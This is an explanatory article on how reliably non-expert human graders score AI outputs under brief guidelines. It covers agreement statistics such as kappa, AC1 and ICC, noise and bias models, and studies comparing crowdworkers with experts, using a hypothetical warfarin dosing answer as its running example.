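# Non-expert human grading of AI outputs: how reliable it is under high-level guidelines

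## Who grades model outputs and how agreement is measured

In human grading of AI outputs, people read what a model has written and score its quality. Developers use the scores to compare models and train new ones, and researchers use them as the standard for checking automatic measures of text quality. Many graders have no background in the subjects they grade, and many work from an instruction no longer than a sentence. They may disagree, in which case a model's score depends on who read its answers. They may also all make the same mistake, which is harder to notice.

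Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, forgot yesterday's tablet and asks a chatbot what to do. The answer opens with some sympathy, explains in plain language how warfarin works, and advises her to take two tablets today. A grader with no medical training sees the question and answer with a single instruction: "Rate how helpful and accurate this answer is, from 1 to 5." The grader gives it a 5 because it is clear, polite and to the point. A cardiologist would give it a 1, because the usual medical advice is not to double up after a missed dose, which raises the risk of bleeding.

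### Graders and their instructions

The person who gave the 5 is a non-expert grader, someone who scores outputs without training or professional experience in the subject the outputs cover. Most non-expert graders are either crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or lay users who rate a product's answers while using it. The cardiologist is an expert grader, someone with professional training in the subject.

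Whether a grader is an expert depends on the subject of the output, so a cardiologist is a non-expert when grading an item about Persian proverbs. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested language models on Persian idioms and proverbs, including fakes made by changing one word of a real saying. For example, one fake replaces "moon" with "sun" in the proverb that the moon won't stay behind the clouds. The paper reports that only native speakers with a strong grounding in the culture could tell the subtler fakes from real sayings. A study that reports using "expert graders" without naming their field is therefore incomplete. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that experts also vary among themselves, and that a homogeneous group of them may agree partly because its members share a bias.

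The instruction in the warfarin task is a high-level guideline because it names general qualities, helpfulness and accuracy, without saying what earns each score. A rubric is a written list of criteria that states what counts as meeting each one. For the warfarin question, it might award one point if the answer tells the patient not to take a double dose, one if it names the signs of bleeding that need urgent care, and one if it refers her to the clinic that manages her treatment. Using the first criterion, a non-expert who knows nothing about warfarin can mark the answer down. But someone who knows about warfarin has to write that criterion, and it applies only to this question.

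Written criteria do not always supply the knowledge graders lack. Annotators in the Persian study had three labels for a model's output: "correct" for a real expression with the right meaning, "incorrect" for a real expression with the wrong meaning, and "hallucinated" for a literal phrase or an expression that does not exist. These definitions are easy to understand, but applying them requires knowing which expressions exist.

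Research on generated text has long used vague grading instructions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count of 478 evaluation questions from 165 papers. Those papers left the criterion undefined for 279 of the questions and unnamed for 98, and they used "fluency" for 15 different criteria. AI companies also write guidelines for their graders, some of them far longer than a sentence. Precise instructions can be slow and expensive to follow. One detailed protocol for finding factual errors, also described in the survey, produced high agreement, but annotating a 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

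The 1-to-5 format is a Likert scale, an ordered row of points that may carry labels, such as 1 for "very unhelpful" and 5 for "very helpful". Gehrmann and colleagues report that 82 of 147 studies, or 56%, used one. The points have an order, but a grader may not treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and two graders may mean different things by a 4. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem because the grader only picks the better of two answers to the warfarin question. But the grader then has no fixed standard, so if both answers recommend a double dose, one of them still wins. The older evidence on which format works better is mixed. Some researchers found rating scales unintuitive and prone to low agreement, and others found that scales and rankings put systems in much the same order.

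### Reliability and validity

If five non-experts all give the warfarin answer a 5, their grades are excellent by any measure of consistency, and they would probably give the same grades again next week. But all five would be wrong, and no one could tell that from the scores alone.

The case shows the difference between reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent grading of the same outputs gives the same scores. Validity is the degree to which the scores measure the quality people think they measure. The five graders are reliable, and their scores have some validity as a measure of how clear and pleasant the answer is, but none as a measure of accuracy. Adding five more graders of the same kind would not help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between graders.

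Some reliability is still necessary, because scores that vary at random cannot measure anything. But careful graders can also disagree. Two cardiologists who both spot the double dose may give the answer a 1 and a 3, because one looks only at the dangerous advice and the other gives some credit for the explanation. The guideline combines both qualities into one score and leaves the graders to decide how to weight them. James argues more generally that an oversimplified or biased guideline can produce high agreement, and that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material.

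Shared ignorance can produce agreement in real data, because people who cannot tell the categories apart tend to choose the familiar one. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials as parallel, crossover or factorial. The evaluators agreed 72% of the time and classified most of the trials as parallel, which is by far the most common design. The researchers attributed the dominance of "parallel" partly to the evaluators' lack of expertise in recognising the less common designs.

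### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different graders give the same output the same score, is percent agreement:

Po = number of items given the same score ÷ total number of items

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it is also easy to inflate. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, gives an artificial example in which one observer says "No" to 80 of 100 cases and another says "No" to all of them. They agree on 80% of the cases, although the second observer could have given the same answers without looking. A grader who accepts every answer unread will also show high agreement wherever most answers are acceptable.

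Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what the graders' overall scoring habits would produce by chance. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from each grader's overall rates of accepting and rejecting, assuming the two graders' verdicts are independent. The numerator is the actual agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it. For the observer who always says "No", kappa is exactly 0.

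Here is a full example. Two graders each accept or reject the same 100 answers.

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First grader rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 answers, so Po is 0.85. The first grader accepts 88% and the second 87%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the answers and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016, so Pe is about 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 using the unrounded Pe. The 85% agreement is therefore less than a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

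Plain kappa fits two graders and unordered categories, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more graders. On a Likert scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, whereas weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. In another of the University of York examples, a health visitor and a family doctor rated the physical health of 366 patients from "poor" to "excellent". Unweighted kappa was 0.13. Kappa was 0.23 when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance between the two ratings, and 0.35 when the penalty grew with the square of the distance. Because the choice of weights can change kappa this much on the same ratings, there is good reason to fix the weights before seeing the data and to report them.

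Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. Alpha works with any number of graders, with categories or numbers, and with missing grades, which makes it suitable for crowdsourcing, where each worker usually grades only part of the set. With two graders and two labels, alpha is close to kappa, and in the example above it is 0.32.

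The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or random error. It has several versions, which can give different results. If one grader gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, percent agreement is zero. The ICC for consistency is 1, because both graders order and space the answers identically. The ICC for absolute agreement is about 0.77, because it counts the constant gap between the graders as error. That gap doesn't affect the ranking of models if both graders score every model, but it can change which model ranks higher if the lenient grader scores one model and the harsh grader scores another. Other versions measure the reliability of several graders' average score instead of a single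 grader's, so researchers need to say which version they report.

### High agreement with low kappa

The kappa of 0.31 is low in large part because both graders accept nearly everything. If the same 15 disagreements remained but the graders jointly accepted 43 answers and jointly rejected 42, agreement would still be 85%. Chance agreement would drop to 50%, however, and kappa would rise to 0.70.

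A short derivation in the University of York notes shows the general pattern. Let p be the share of answers that are truly acceptable, and let each of two graders judge any answer correctly with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)², whatever p is. Chance agreement does depend on p, and working it through gives

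kappa = p(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − q) ÷ (1 − 2q)² + p(1 − p)]

Two graders who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the answers in any batch. Kappa is 0.64 if half the answers are acceptable but 0.25 if 95% are, even though the graders are just as accurate. These figures assume that graders are equally good at recognising sound and faulty answers. That is a strong assumption, but the effect does not depend on it.

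Real labels show the same pattern. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied whether benchmarks (sets of test questions for models) translated from English can stand in for ones written in the local language. Professional annotators labelled exam and quiz questions, rather than AI answers, as culturally sensitive or not. Three native speakers per language labelled 100 questions each. AC1 in the table below is another chance-corrected measure, developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

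| Language | Questions that the majority labelled sensitive | All three agree | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 97% | 84% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Norwegian | 75% | 65% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Lithuanian | 66% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Swedish | 59% | 83% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Estonian | 22% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The Danish annotators had the lowest kappa of the five groups, well below the Norwegians, even though the Danes were unanimous far more often. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 277 of the 300 Danish ratings were "sensitive". Two people who use one label that often will agree by chance about 86% of the time, and the Danish pairs agreed only slightly more often, 89% of the time.

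The low kappa may be partly an artefact, but it also reflects real disagreement. The published counts imply that the 23 "not sensitive" ratings fell on 18 questions, and that all three annotators gave that rating to only two of them. The annotators were nearly unanimous on the clear cases but mostly disagreed about which questions were the exceptions. The kappa of 0.25 is therefore a fair warning for anyone trying to identify those exceptions.

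Gwet's measure, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For two labels, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all ratings that carry the first label. It never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes much more common than the other. For the Danish ratings, chance agreement is 14% under AC1 and 86% under kappa, so the same observed agreement gives an AC1 of 0.88. In the example with 100 answers, AC1 is 0.81 and kappa is 0.31.

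Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer kappa or AC1. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa uses every rating to estimate chance agreement, as though the graders had assigned all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the current debate. Simulations favour AC1 for small samples with lopsided labels, because its value often varies less from sample to sample. However, Vach and Gerke argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of repairing the old estimate.

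The case against relying on AC1 alone for non-expert grading looks strong. AC1 stays high when graders fall back on the default answer, so it is a poor guide to whether they can spot anything else. It is about 0.76 for the observer who says "No" to everything. Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 for general use, but their evaluators who could not recognise unusual trial designs had an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.23.

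Reporting agreement separately for each label is more informative than either coefficient. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two veterinary eye specialists who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs for breeding. The specialists agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was only 0.18. Agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". At least one specialist said "no" to eight eyes, and both said it to one of them. When the researchers rebalanced the data by hand without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. In the example with 100 answers, the same calculation gives 91% agreement on acceptances and 40% on rejections.

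The effect is common in the grading of AI outputs, where most answers from a strong model are acceptable and most from a weak one are not. Hosseini and colleagues used an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) to check one weak model's translations of idioms. The judge matched the human labels 73% of the time, but kappa was 0.15. The human annotators had labelled 94% of those translations "hallucinated". Weighting kappa does not necessarily help. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on a system that extracts the reasoning from court rulings, two annotators rated the form of the summaries. They gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

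### Cut-offs for kappa

Researchers often describe kappa values using the scale in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which labels agreement "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch call these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records by how certain they were of a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of one group of patients and 48% of the other, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Despite Landis and Koch's caveat, most of the imaging studies that report kappa still interpret it with this scale, according to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review.

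The labels for kappa values differ between scales. A kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on two others that Kowalska and colleagues cite. Even on one scale, the same graders can move from "fair" to "substantial" when the mix of answers changes. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the labels do not carry over to AC1. Someone who applied them anyway could call the Danish ratings either "fair" or "almost perfect".

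Samples are often too small to support labels such as "substantial". In the example with 100 answers, the standard formula for kappa's error gives a 95% confidence interval around 0.31 that runs from about zero to 0.63, or from no agreement beyond chance to "substantial" agreement. A hundred items was the median sample size for human evaluations of generated text in the literature that Gehrmann and colleagues surveyed. How much agreement is enough depends on how the scores will be used. A kappa of 0.5 may be high enough for choosing between two writing styles, where a mistake does little harm, and far too low for deciding which medical answers to send to patients.

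### Sensitivity and specificity

Agreement, whether or not it is corrected for chance, compares graders with each other. Measuring whether they catch faults requires comparing their grades with the truth. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that graders flag, and specificity is the share of faultless outputs that they leave unflagged.

In a hypothetical set of 100 medical answers, ten contain dangerous advice. A grader flags four of those ten (40% sensitivity) and correctly passes 81 of the 90 sound answers (90% specificity). The grader is right about 85 answers, but a grader who never flags anything would be right about 90. Overall accuracy, much like percent agreement, hides the failure that matters most here, which is missing dangerous advice. A more suspicious grader will catch more of the dangerous answers but also flag more of the sound ones. Which mistake is worse depends on what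 happens to an answer after grading.

If a second grader with the same training and blind spots flags the same 13 answers in the batch, percent agreement is 100% and kappa and AC1 are both 1, but both graders have missed six of the ten dangerous answers.

To calculate sensitivity and specificity, researchers need to know which outputs are faulty, and they cannot learn this from agreement between non-experts. They either rely on expert graders or plant errors themselves. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, and expert verdicts are also uncertain. The two eye specialists had similar clinical experience and used the same grading scheme, but of the eyes that at least one of them would have ruled out, they agreed on only one.

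## Why missing expertise and coarse instructions make scores vary

Two cardiologists who both notice the double dose in the warfarin answer may give it a 1 and a 3, while five people with no medical training all give it a 5. A short formula for what goes into a score can account for both results and shows which errors shrink when researchers hire more graders.

### A model of a single score

Suppose an answer has only two qualities, correctness (C) and fluency (F), each on the same 1-to-5 scale as the score. A grader who can see both gives the answer

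score = w × C + (1 − w) × F + leniency + noise

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score that this grader thinks correctness deserves. Leniency is how many points higher or lower this grader scores everything than other graders do. Noise covers whatever changes from day to day, such as tiredness. Real graders consider more than two qualities and rarely do sums, so the formula describes the scores they give, not how they think.

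The warfarin answer has a C of 1 and an F of 5. The cardiologist who gives it a 1 uses a w of 1, and the one who gives it a 3 uses a w of 0.5. The instruction doesn't specify w, so each cardiologist chooses one.

Under a vague instruction, we should expect experts to disagree most about answers that are well written but wrong, or right but badly written. Without leniency and noise, the score equals F + w × (C − F), so the standard deviation in scores that comes from the weights is the gap between C and F multiplied by the standard deviation of w. If w has a standard deviation of 0.25 across a panel of cardiologists, their scores for the warfarin answer will have a standard deviation of 1 point. For an answer with a C of 4 and an F of 5, it will be 0.25 points.

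Researchers can decide in advance how much each criterion counts, so that graders don't have to. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately and combine the scores using stated weights. One of their test sets contains 1,240 student answers to chemistry exam questions, which teaching assistants had marked against lists of criteria. The data did not include the weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch inferred them from the total scores. The weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals. The assistants were presumably awarding a set number of points per criterion. Graders given only a one-sentence instruction could not be expected to share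 a single set of weights in this way.

### How a visible quality replaces a hidden one

A grader with no medical training can see F but not C, and has to put some estimate in its place:

estimated correctness = s × C + (1 − s) × V

V is a visible quality that the grader treats as a sign of correctness, such as fluency, length or a confident tone. The number s is how much of the real correctness the grader can see, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. If the grader goes by fluency, the score becomes F + w × s × (C − F), again leaving out leniency and noise. For the warfarin answer this gives:

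| Grader | Weight on correctness (w) | Correctness the grader can see (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist who looks only at the advice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cardiologist who weights both equally | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Non-expert who tries to judge only the advice | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Non-expert who weights both equally | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

The non-experts agree because fluency now determines both parts of the score, so their different weights no longer matter. Because w and s are multiplied, telling a grader whose s is 0 to put accuracy first raises w but leaves the score at 5.

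Missing expertise can also make graders disagree. Suppose the warfarin answer is short but fluent. One non-expert judges accuracy by length and sets V at 2, while another judges it by fluency. With equal weights, the first gives the answer 3.5 and the second gives it 5. The apparent consistency of a group of non-experts therefore depends partly on whether they all use the same substitute for accuracy.

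A rubric can fix w by stating the weights, and can raise s by including a criterion such as "tells the patient not to take a double dose".

Psychologists call this kind of replacement attribute substitution. In his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman describes it as judging a "target attribute" by a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious student with a need for order and little sympathy for other people. They ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. The experimenters had told them that the sketch came from unreliable tests, so the students should have relied mostly on how many people study each field. Instead, their average ranking correlated at 0.97 with another group's ranking of how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each field.

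According to Kahneman, people do not normally notice the substitution, but training can reduce it. In one of his examples, a picture shows two horses that are the same size on the page, but one looks much bigger because the viewer sees the scene in depth. Painters and experienced photographers judge the size on the page better than other people do, which the model represents as a higher s.

People who seem to substitute one question for another may simply understand the question differently. Kahneman rejects this explanation for the probability experiments, because educated people do not think "probable" means "similar". His reply is less convincing for "helpful", since a grader may reasonably think a helpful answer is a clear one. A 5 for the warfarin answer could come from a low w, meaning the grader doesn't much care about accuracy, or from a low s, meaning the grader can't tell whether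 the answer is accurate. To distinguish these two causes, an experimenter has to vary accuracy and style separately. Similarly, Rao and Callison-Burch included factually wrong but naturally written replies in a chatbot test set to expose graders that rely on one overall impression.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Two older bodies of work divide the disagreement between graders into similar parts. In the book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, gives the example of oncologists outlining the area to irradiate. Level noise occurs when one oncologist consistently draws larger areas than another. Pattern noise occurs when they respond differently to particular cases, such as certain types of tumour. Occasion noise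 is the part of pattern noise caused by passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. The square of the total noise is the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise.

In the model, leniency is level noise. Differences in w, in s and in the choice of substitute are stable pattern noise, because they recur whenever the same grader grades the same kind of answer. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) similarly distinguishes systematic differences in how annotators interpret the criteria from mismatches between the label an annotator reports and what the annotator thinks, which can result from fatigue, a lack of expertise or ambiguous instructions.

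Generalizability theory is a statistical method for measuring these components. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan, Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb later wrote introductions to it. In the simplest design, every grader scores every answer once, and the variance of the scores splits into three parts:

variance of scores = variance between answers + variance between graders + residual

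The variance between graders comes from differences in leniency. The residual contains everything else, including disagreements about which of two answers is better. It includes both stable pattern noise and occasion noise, which researchers can separate only by having the same graders score the same answers again.

Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, works through a larger, hypothetical design in which every rater scores every person's essay on every prompt. The same design fits a comparison of AI models, with models in place of the persons and questions in place of the prompts. His variance components are:

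- 0.25 between persons, which is the part the investigator wants to measure
- 0.06 between prompts, because some are harder than others
- 0.02 between raters, because some are stricter than others
- 0.15 between persons from prompt to prompt, because a person who does well on one may do badly on another
- 0.04 between persons from rater to rater, because raters rank people differently
- 0.12 for the remaining error

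The last three components affect who ranks above whom. Averaging divides each one by the number of prompts, raters or both. With three prompts and two raters, the error in the ranking is 0.15 ÷ 3 + 0.04 ÷ 2 + 0.12 ÷ 6 = 0.09, and its reliability is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise this only to 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83, because the error from using only three prompts would remain. An AI comparison with the same components and three questions would also be limited to 0.83.

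The variance components also help researchers decide how to assign graders. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) uses invented data in which judges time soldiers loading and clearing a revolver. The judges' overall tendency to time fast or slow has a variance of 2.45, while their disagreement about particular soldiers has a variance of 8.75. Shavelson concludes that the test needs several judges and that the same ones should time every soldier.

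Generalizability theory is used to estimate a person's "universe score", the average score over all the raters and prompts the investigator would accept. Brennan notes that investigators choose which raters to accept. One might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another might be interested in high school teachers. If researchers accept any crowdworker, and crowdworkers give the warfarin answer a 5 on average, its universe score is 5, and the crowdworkers' shared mistake counts as signal.

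### What averaging does

Let S be the variance of the universe scores across answers and E the error variance of a single grader. The reliability of one grader is r = S ÷ (S + E). If the graders' errors are independent, averaging k graders divides E by k, and the reliability of the average is

R = S ÷ (S + E ÷ k) = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how lengthening a test changes its reliability. For a single-grader reliability of 0.2:

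| Graders | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The gains from adding graders shrink quickly. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 20 more graders, more than it took to reach 0.8. The starting value of 0.2 is close to Sibony's figure for workplace performance ratings. He told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a rating reflects the employee's actual performance.

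The formula assumes the graders are different people. If one person grades the same answer 16 times, only occasion noise averages out, and that person's leniency, weights and substitutes remain.

Averaging works well when graders can perceive the quality they are rating. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate how "typical" sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average of 20 ratings per sentence correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency in a large collection of Reddit comments. The researchers chose Reddit partly because crowdworkers are familiar with it. People who read casual English every day have enough experience to judge which sentences are typical, even if any one person's ratings are unreliable.

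The warfarin answer is different. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, quotes Kahneman's equation for the total error, in which bias is the average error and noise is the variability of the errors:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Averaging the scores of k independent graders reduces the noise term to noise² ÷ k but leaves the bias term unchanged. Suppose the right score for the warfarin answer is a 3, as it would be with equal weights, and non-experts give it a 5 on average, a bias of 2 points. If their individual scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5 (ignoring the top of the scale), one grader's typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, is 2.5 points. Averaging ten graders' scores lowers it to 2.06, and averaging a thousand lowers it to 2.00.

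The same limit applies across a whole set of answers. Suppose the universe scores of a group of non-experts have a correlation of 0.3 with correctness. By a standard result in test theory, the correlation between observed scores and correctness is then 0.3 times the square root of the reliability. For one grader with a reliability of 0.2, that is 0.13. Averaging 16 such graders raises the reliability to 0.8 and the correlation to 0.27, but the scores are still a poor measure of correctness, and adding more graders cannot raise the correlation above 0.3.

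Researchers can measure noise, but not bias, without knowing the right answer. In the interview with Nesterak, Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to people who do the same job and measures how much their judgments differ. At an insurance company, executives expected differences of about 10% between underwriters, but the audit found about 55%. If five non-experts all gave the warfarin answer a 5, the same audit would find no noise, and researchers would need an outside standard, such as an expert-graded sample, to detect their bias.

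### Majority votes and correlated errors

In many grading tasks, each grader gives a verdict, such as whether an answer contains an error, and researchers take the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that if each grader is right with the same probability, independently of the others, adding graders makes the majority more reliable when that probability is above one half and less reliable when it is below.

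If each of three graders independently spots an error with probability p, the majority spots it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is the chance that all three do plus the chance that exactly two do. For a subtle error with p = 0.4, this is 0.064 + 0.288, or about 0.35.

| Chance that one grader spots the error | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
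| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

A majority vote can hide this loss by raising overall accuracy. Five graders like the one in the earlier medical example would each catch four of the ten dangerous answers and wrongly flag nine of the 90 sound ones. If they voted independently, the majority would judge about 92 of the 100 answers correctly, up from 85 for a single grader, because it would wrongly flag fewer than one sound answer. But it would catch only about three of the dangerous ones.

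Rejecting an answer if even one of the five graders flags it avoids this. The graders then catch nine of the ten dangerous answers, but they also reject about 37 of the 90 sound ones. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether an expert then checks every rejected answer.

All of these figures assume that graders are independent, so that once we know whether an answer contains an error, one grader's verdict gives no further information about another's. Graders can violate this assumption without ever speaking to each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the truth to affect each vote separately, not through shared evidence. They doubt that this holds in courtrooms and in many expert panels, where everyone sees the same evidence. Graders of AI outputs all read the same text. If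 it is fluent and wrong, it misleads them together, and adding graders only makes the group surer of what the text suggests.

Differences in how hard errors are to spot have a similar effect. Suppose graders spot obvious errors with probability 0.9 and subtle ones with probability 0.3, and a batch contains equal numbers of each. Each grader spots 60% of the errors on average. A majority of five spots 99% of the obvious errors and 16% of the subtle ones, or about 58% overall, which is slightly worse than one grader alone and well below the 68% that the table above would suggest. Across the batch the verdicts are correlated, because an error that one grader misses is probably a subtle one, which the others are likely to miss too.

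Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2016) argues that the theorem's two main assumptions, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. The example shows this tension. The graders may well be independent on the subtle errors, but they are right about those less than half the time. Across the whole batch they are right more than half the time, but they are no longer independent. The paper also criticises the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. In some later jury theorems, a small group can be the best size.

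Correlated errors also limit how much averaging improves the accuracy of scores. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of 0.3, the average of k graders is only as accurate as the average of k ÷ (1 + 0.3 × (k − 1)) independent graders. Sixteen graders are then about as accurate as three independent ones, and no group can match more than about 3.3. The Spearman–Brown formula does not reflect this limit when researchers estimate r from agreement between the graders, because shared errors increase that agreement.

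### Predictions for experiments

If the model is right, non-experts who rely on the same substitute will agree with each other more than they agree with experts, and adding more non-experts will not close the gap. The gap should be small for qualities any reader can see and large for subtle errors in specialist text. Non-experts' scores should barely change when an error is planted without altering the style, but they should move when only fluency or length changes. More detailed instructions should make expert graders more consistent by fixing how much weight they give each quality. Such instructions should help non-experts find hidden errors only if they supply the missing knowledge or direct graders to a source that has it.

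Some results would count against the model. If non-experts began to catch specialist errors after being told only to be strict about accuracy, s was never close to 0, and the graders had the knowledge but had not been using it. If experts disagreed just as much after receiving fixed weights, something other than weighting caused their disagreement, perhaps uncertainty about the facts.

The theory does not determine the relative sizes of the components, which vary widely between tasks. *Noise* suggests that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, but Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this tentative and think the reverse is true of asylum decisions. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, differences between writers accounted for 31% of the variance, while overall differences in severity between versions of the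 scoring software accounted for less than 0.5%. Most of the error came from versions responding differently to particular writers.

Expertise does not guarantee that differences between the works will account for the largest share of the variance in scores. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) attributed more of the variance in ratings of research quality to the judges than to the works they assessed. Experts given a vague instruction could therefore produce noisier scores than crowdworkers who all reward fluent writing, and still be closer to the truth on average. Which group scores a particular task better depends on the sizes of the bias and the noise, which have to be estimated from data.

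## Experiments comparing non-experts with experts on general text

The average of a few non-experts' grades should match an expert's grade when the non-experts can see the quality they are grading. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provided the best early evidence of this. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to label headlines, word pairs and short passages that already had reference labels, mostly from experts. The text was all written by people rather than AI, but the study used the same kind of grader and the same brief instructions. Ten workers labelled each item, and the researchers averaged their numerical labels or took the majority label.

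| Task | Items | Result for ten workers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate six emotions in a headline | 100 | Correlation of 0.67 with experts | 0.58 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 in a previous study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
| Say which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | None |
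| Choose the right meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

The workers' labels for "president" differed from the reference labels in only one case, and there the reference label turned out to be wrong. The workers had voted nine to one against it.

The paper's estimate that four non-experts equal one expert comes only from the task of rating emotions in headlines, and it is an average across emotions that differed widely. The researchers scored each of six experts by how well their ratings correlated with the average of the other experts' ratings. Matching an expert took two non-experts for anger, disgust or sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten fell slightly short.

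Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought "natural and learnable" for non-experts. Almost any adult can tell that a headline is sad, so the result is weak evidence of how well non-experts do on tasks where they cannot recognize things that experts can.

### Summaries that read well

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, tested crowdworkers on a harder task. In a 2009 competition, computer systems had condensed sets of ten news articles into 100-word summaries, and eight experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality. Gillick and Liu had two crowdworkers score each summary that eight of the systems had written for 44 topics.

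One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups ranked it first for linguistic quality, which makes sense, because the other systems tended to pull sentences out of context. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, but the workers ranked it first.

The workers barely distinguished overall quality from linguistic quality. Across the eight systems, their average scores for the two have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.14 for the experts. (Without the baseline, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.50.) We would expect this if the workers judged a summary's content by how well it read.

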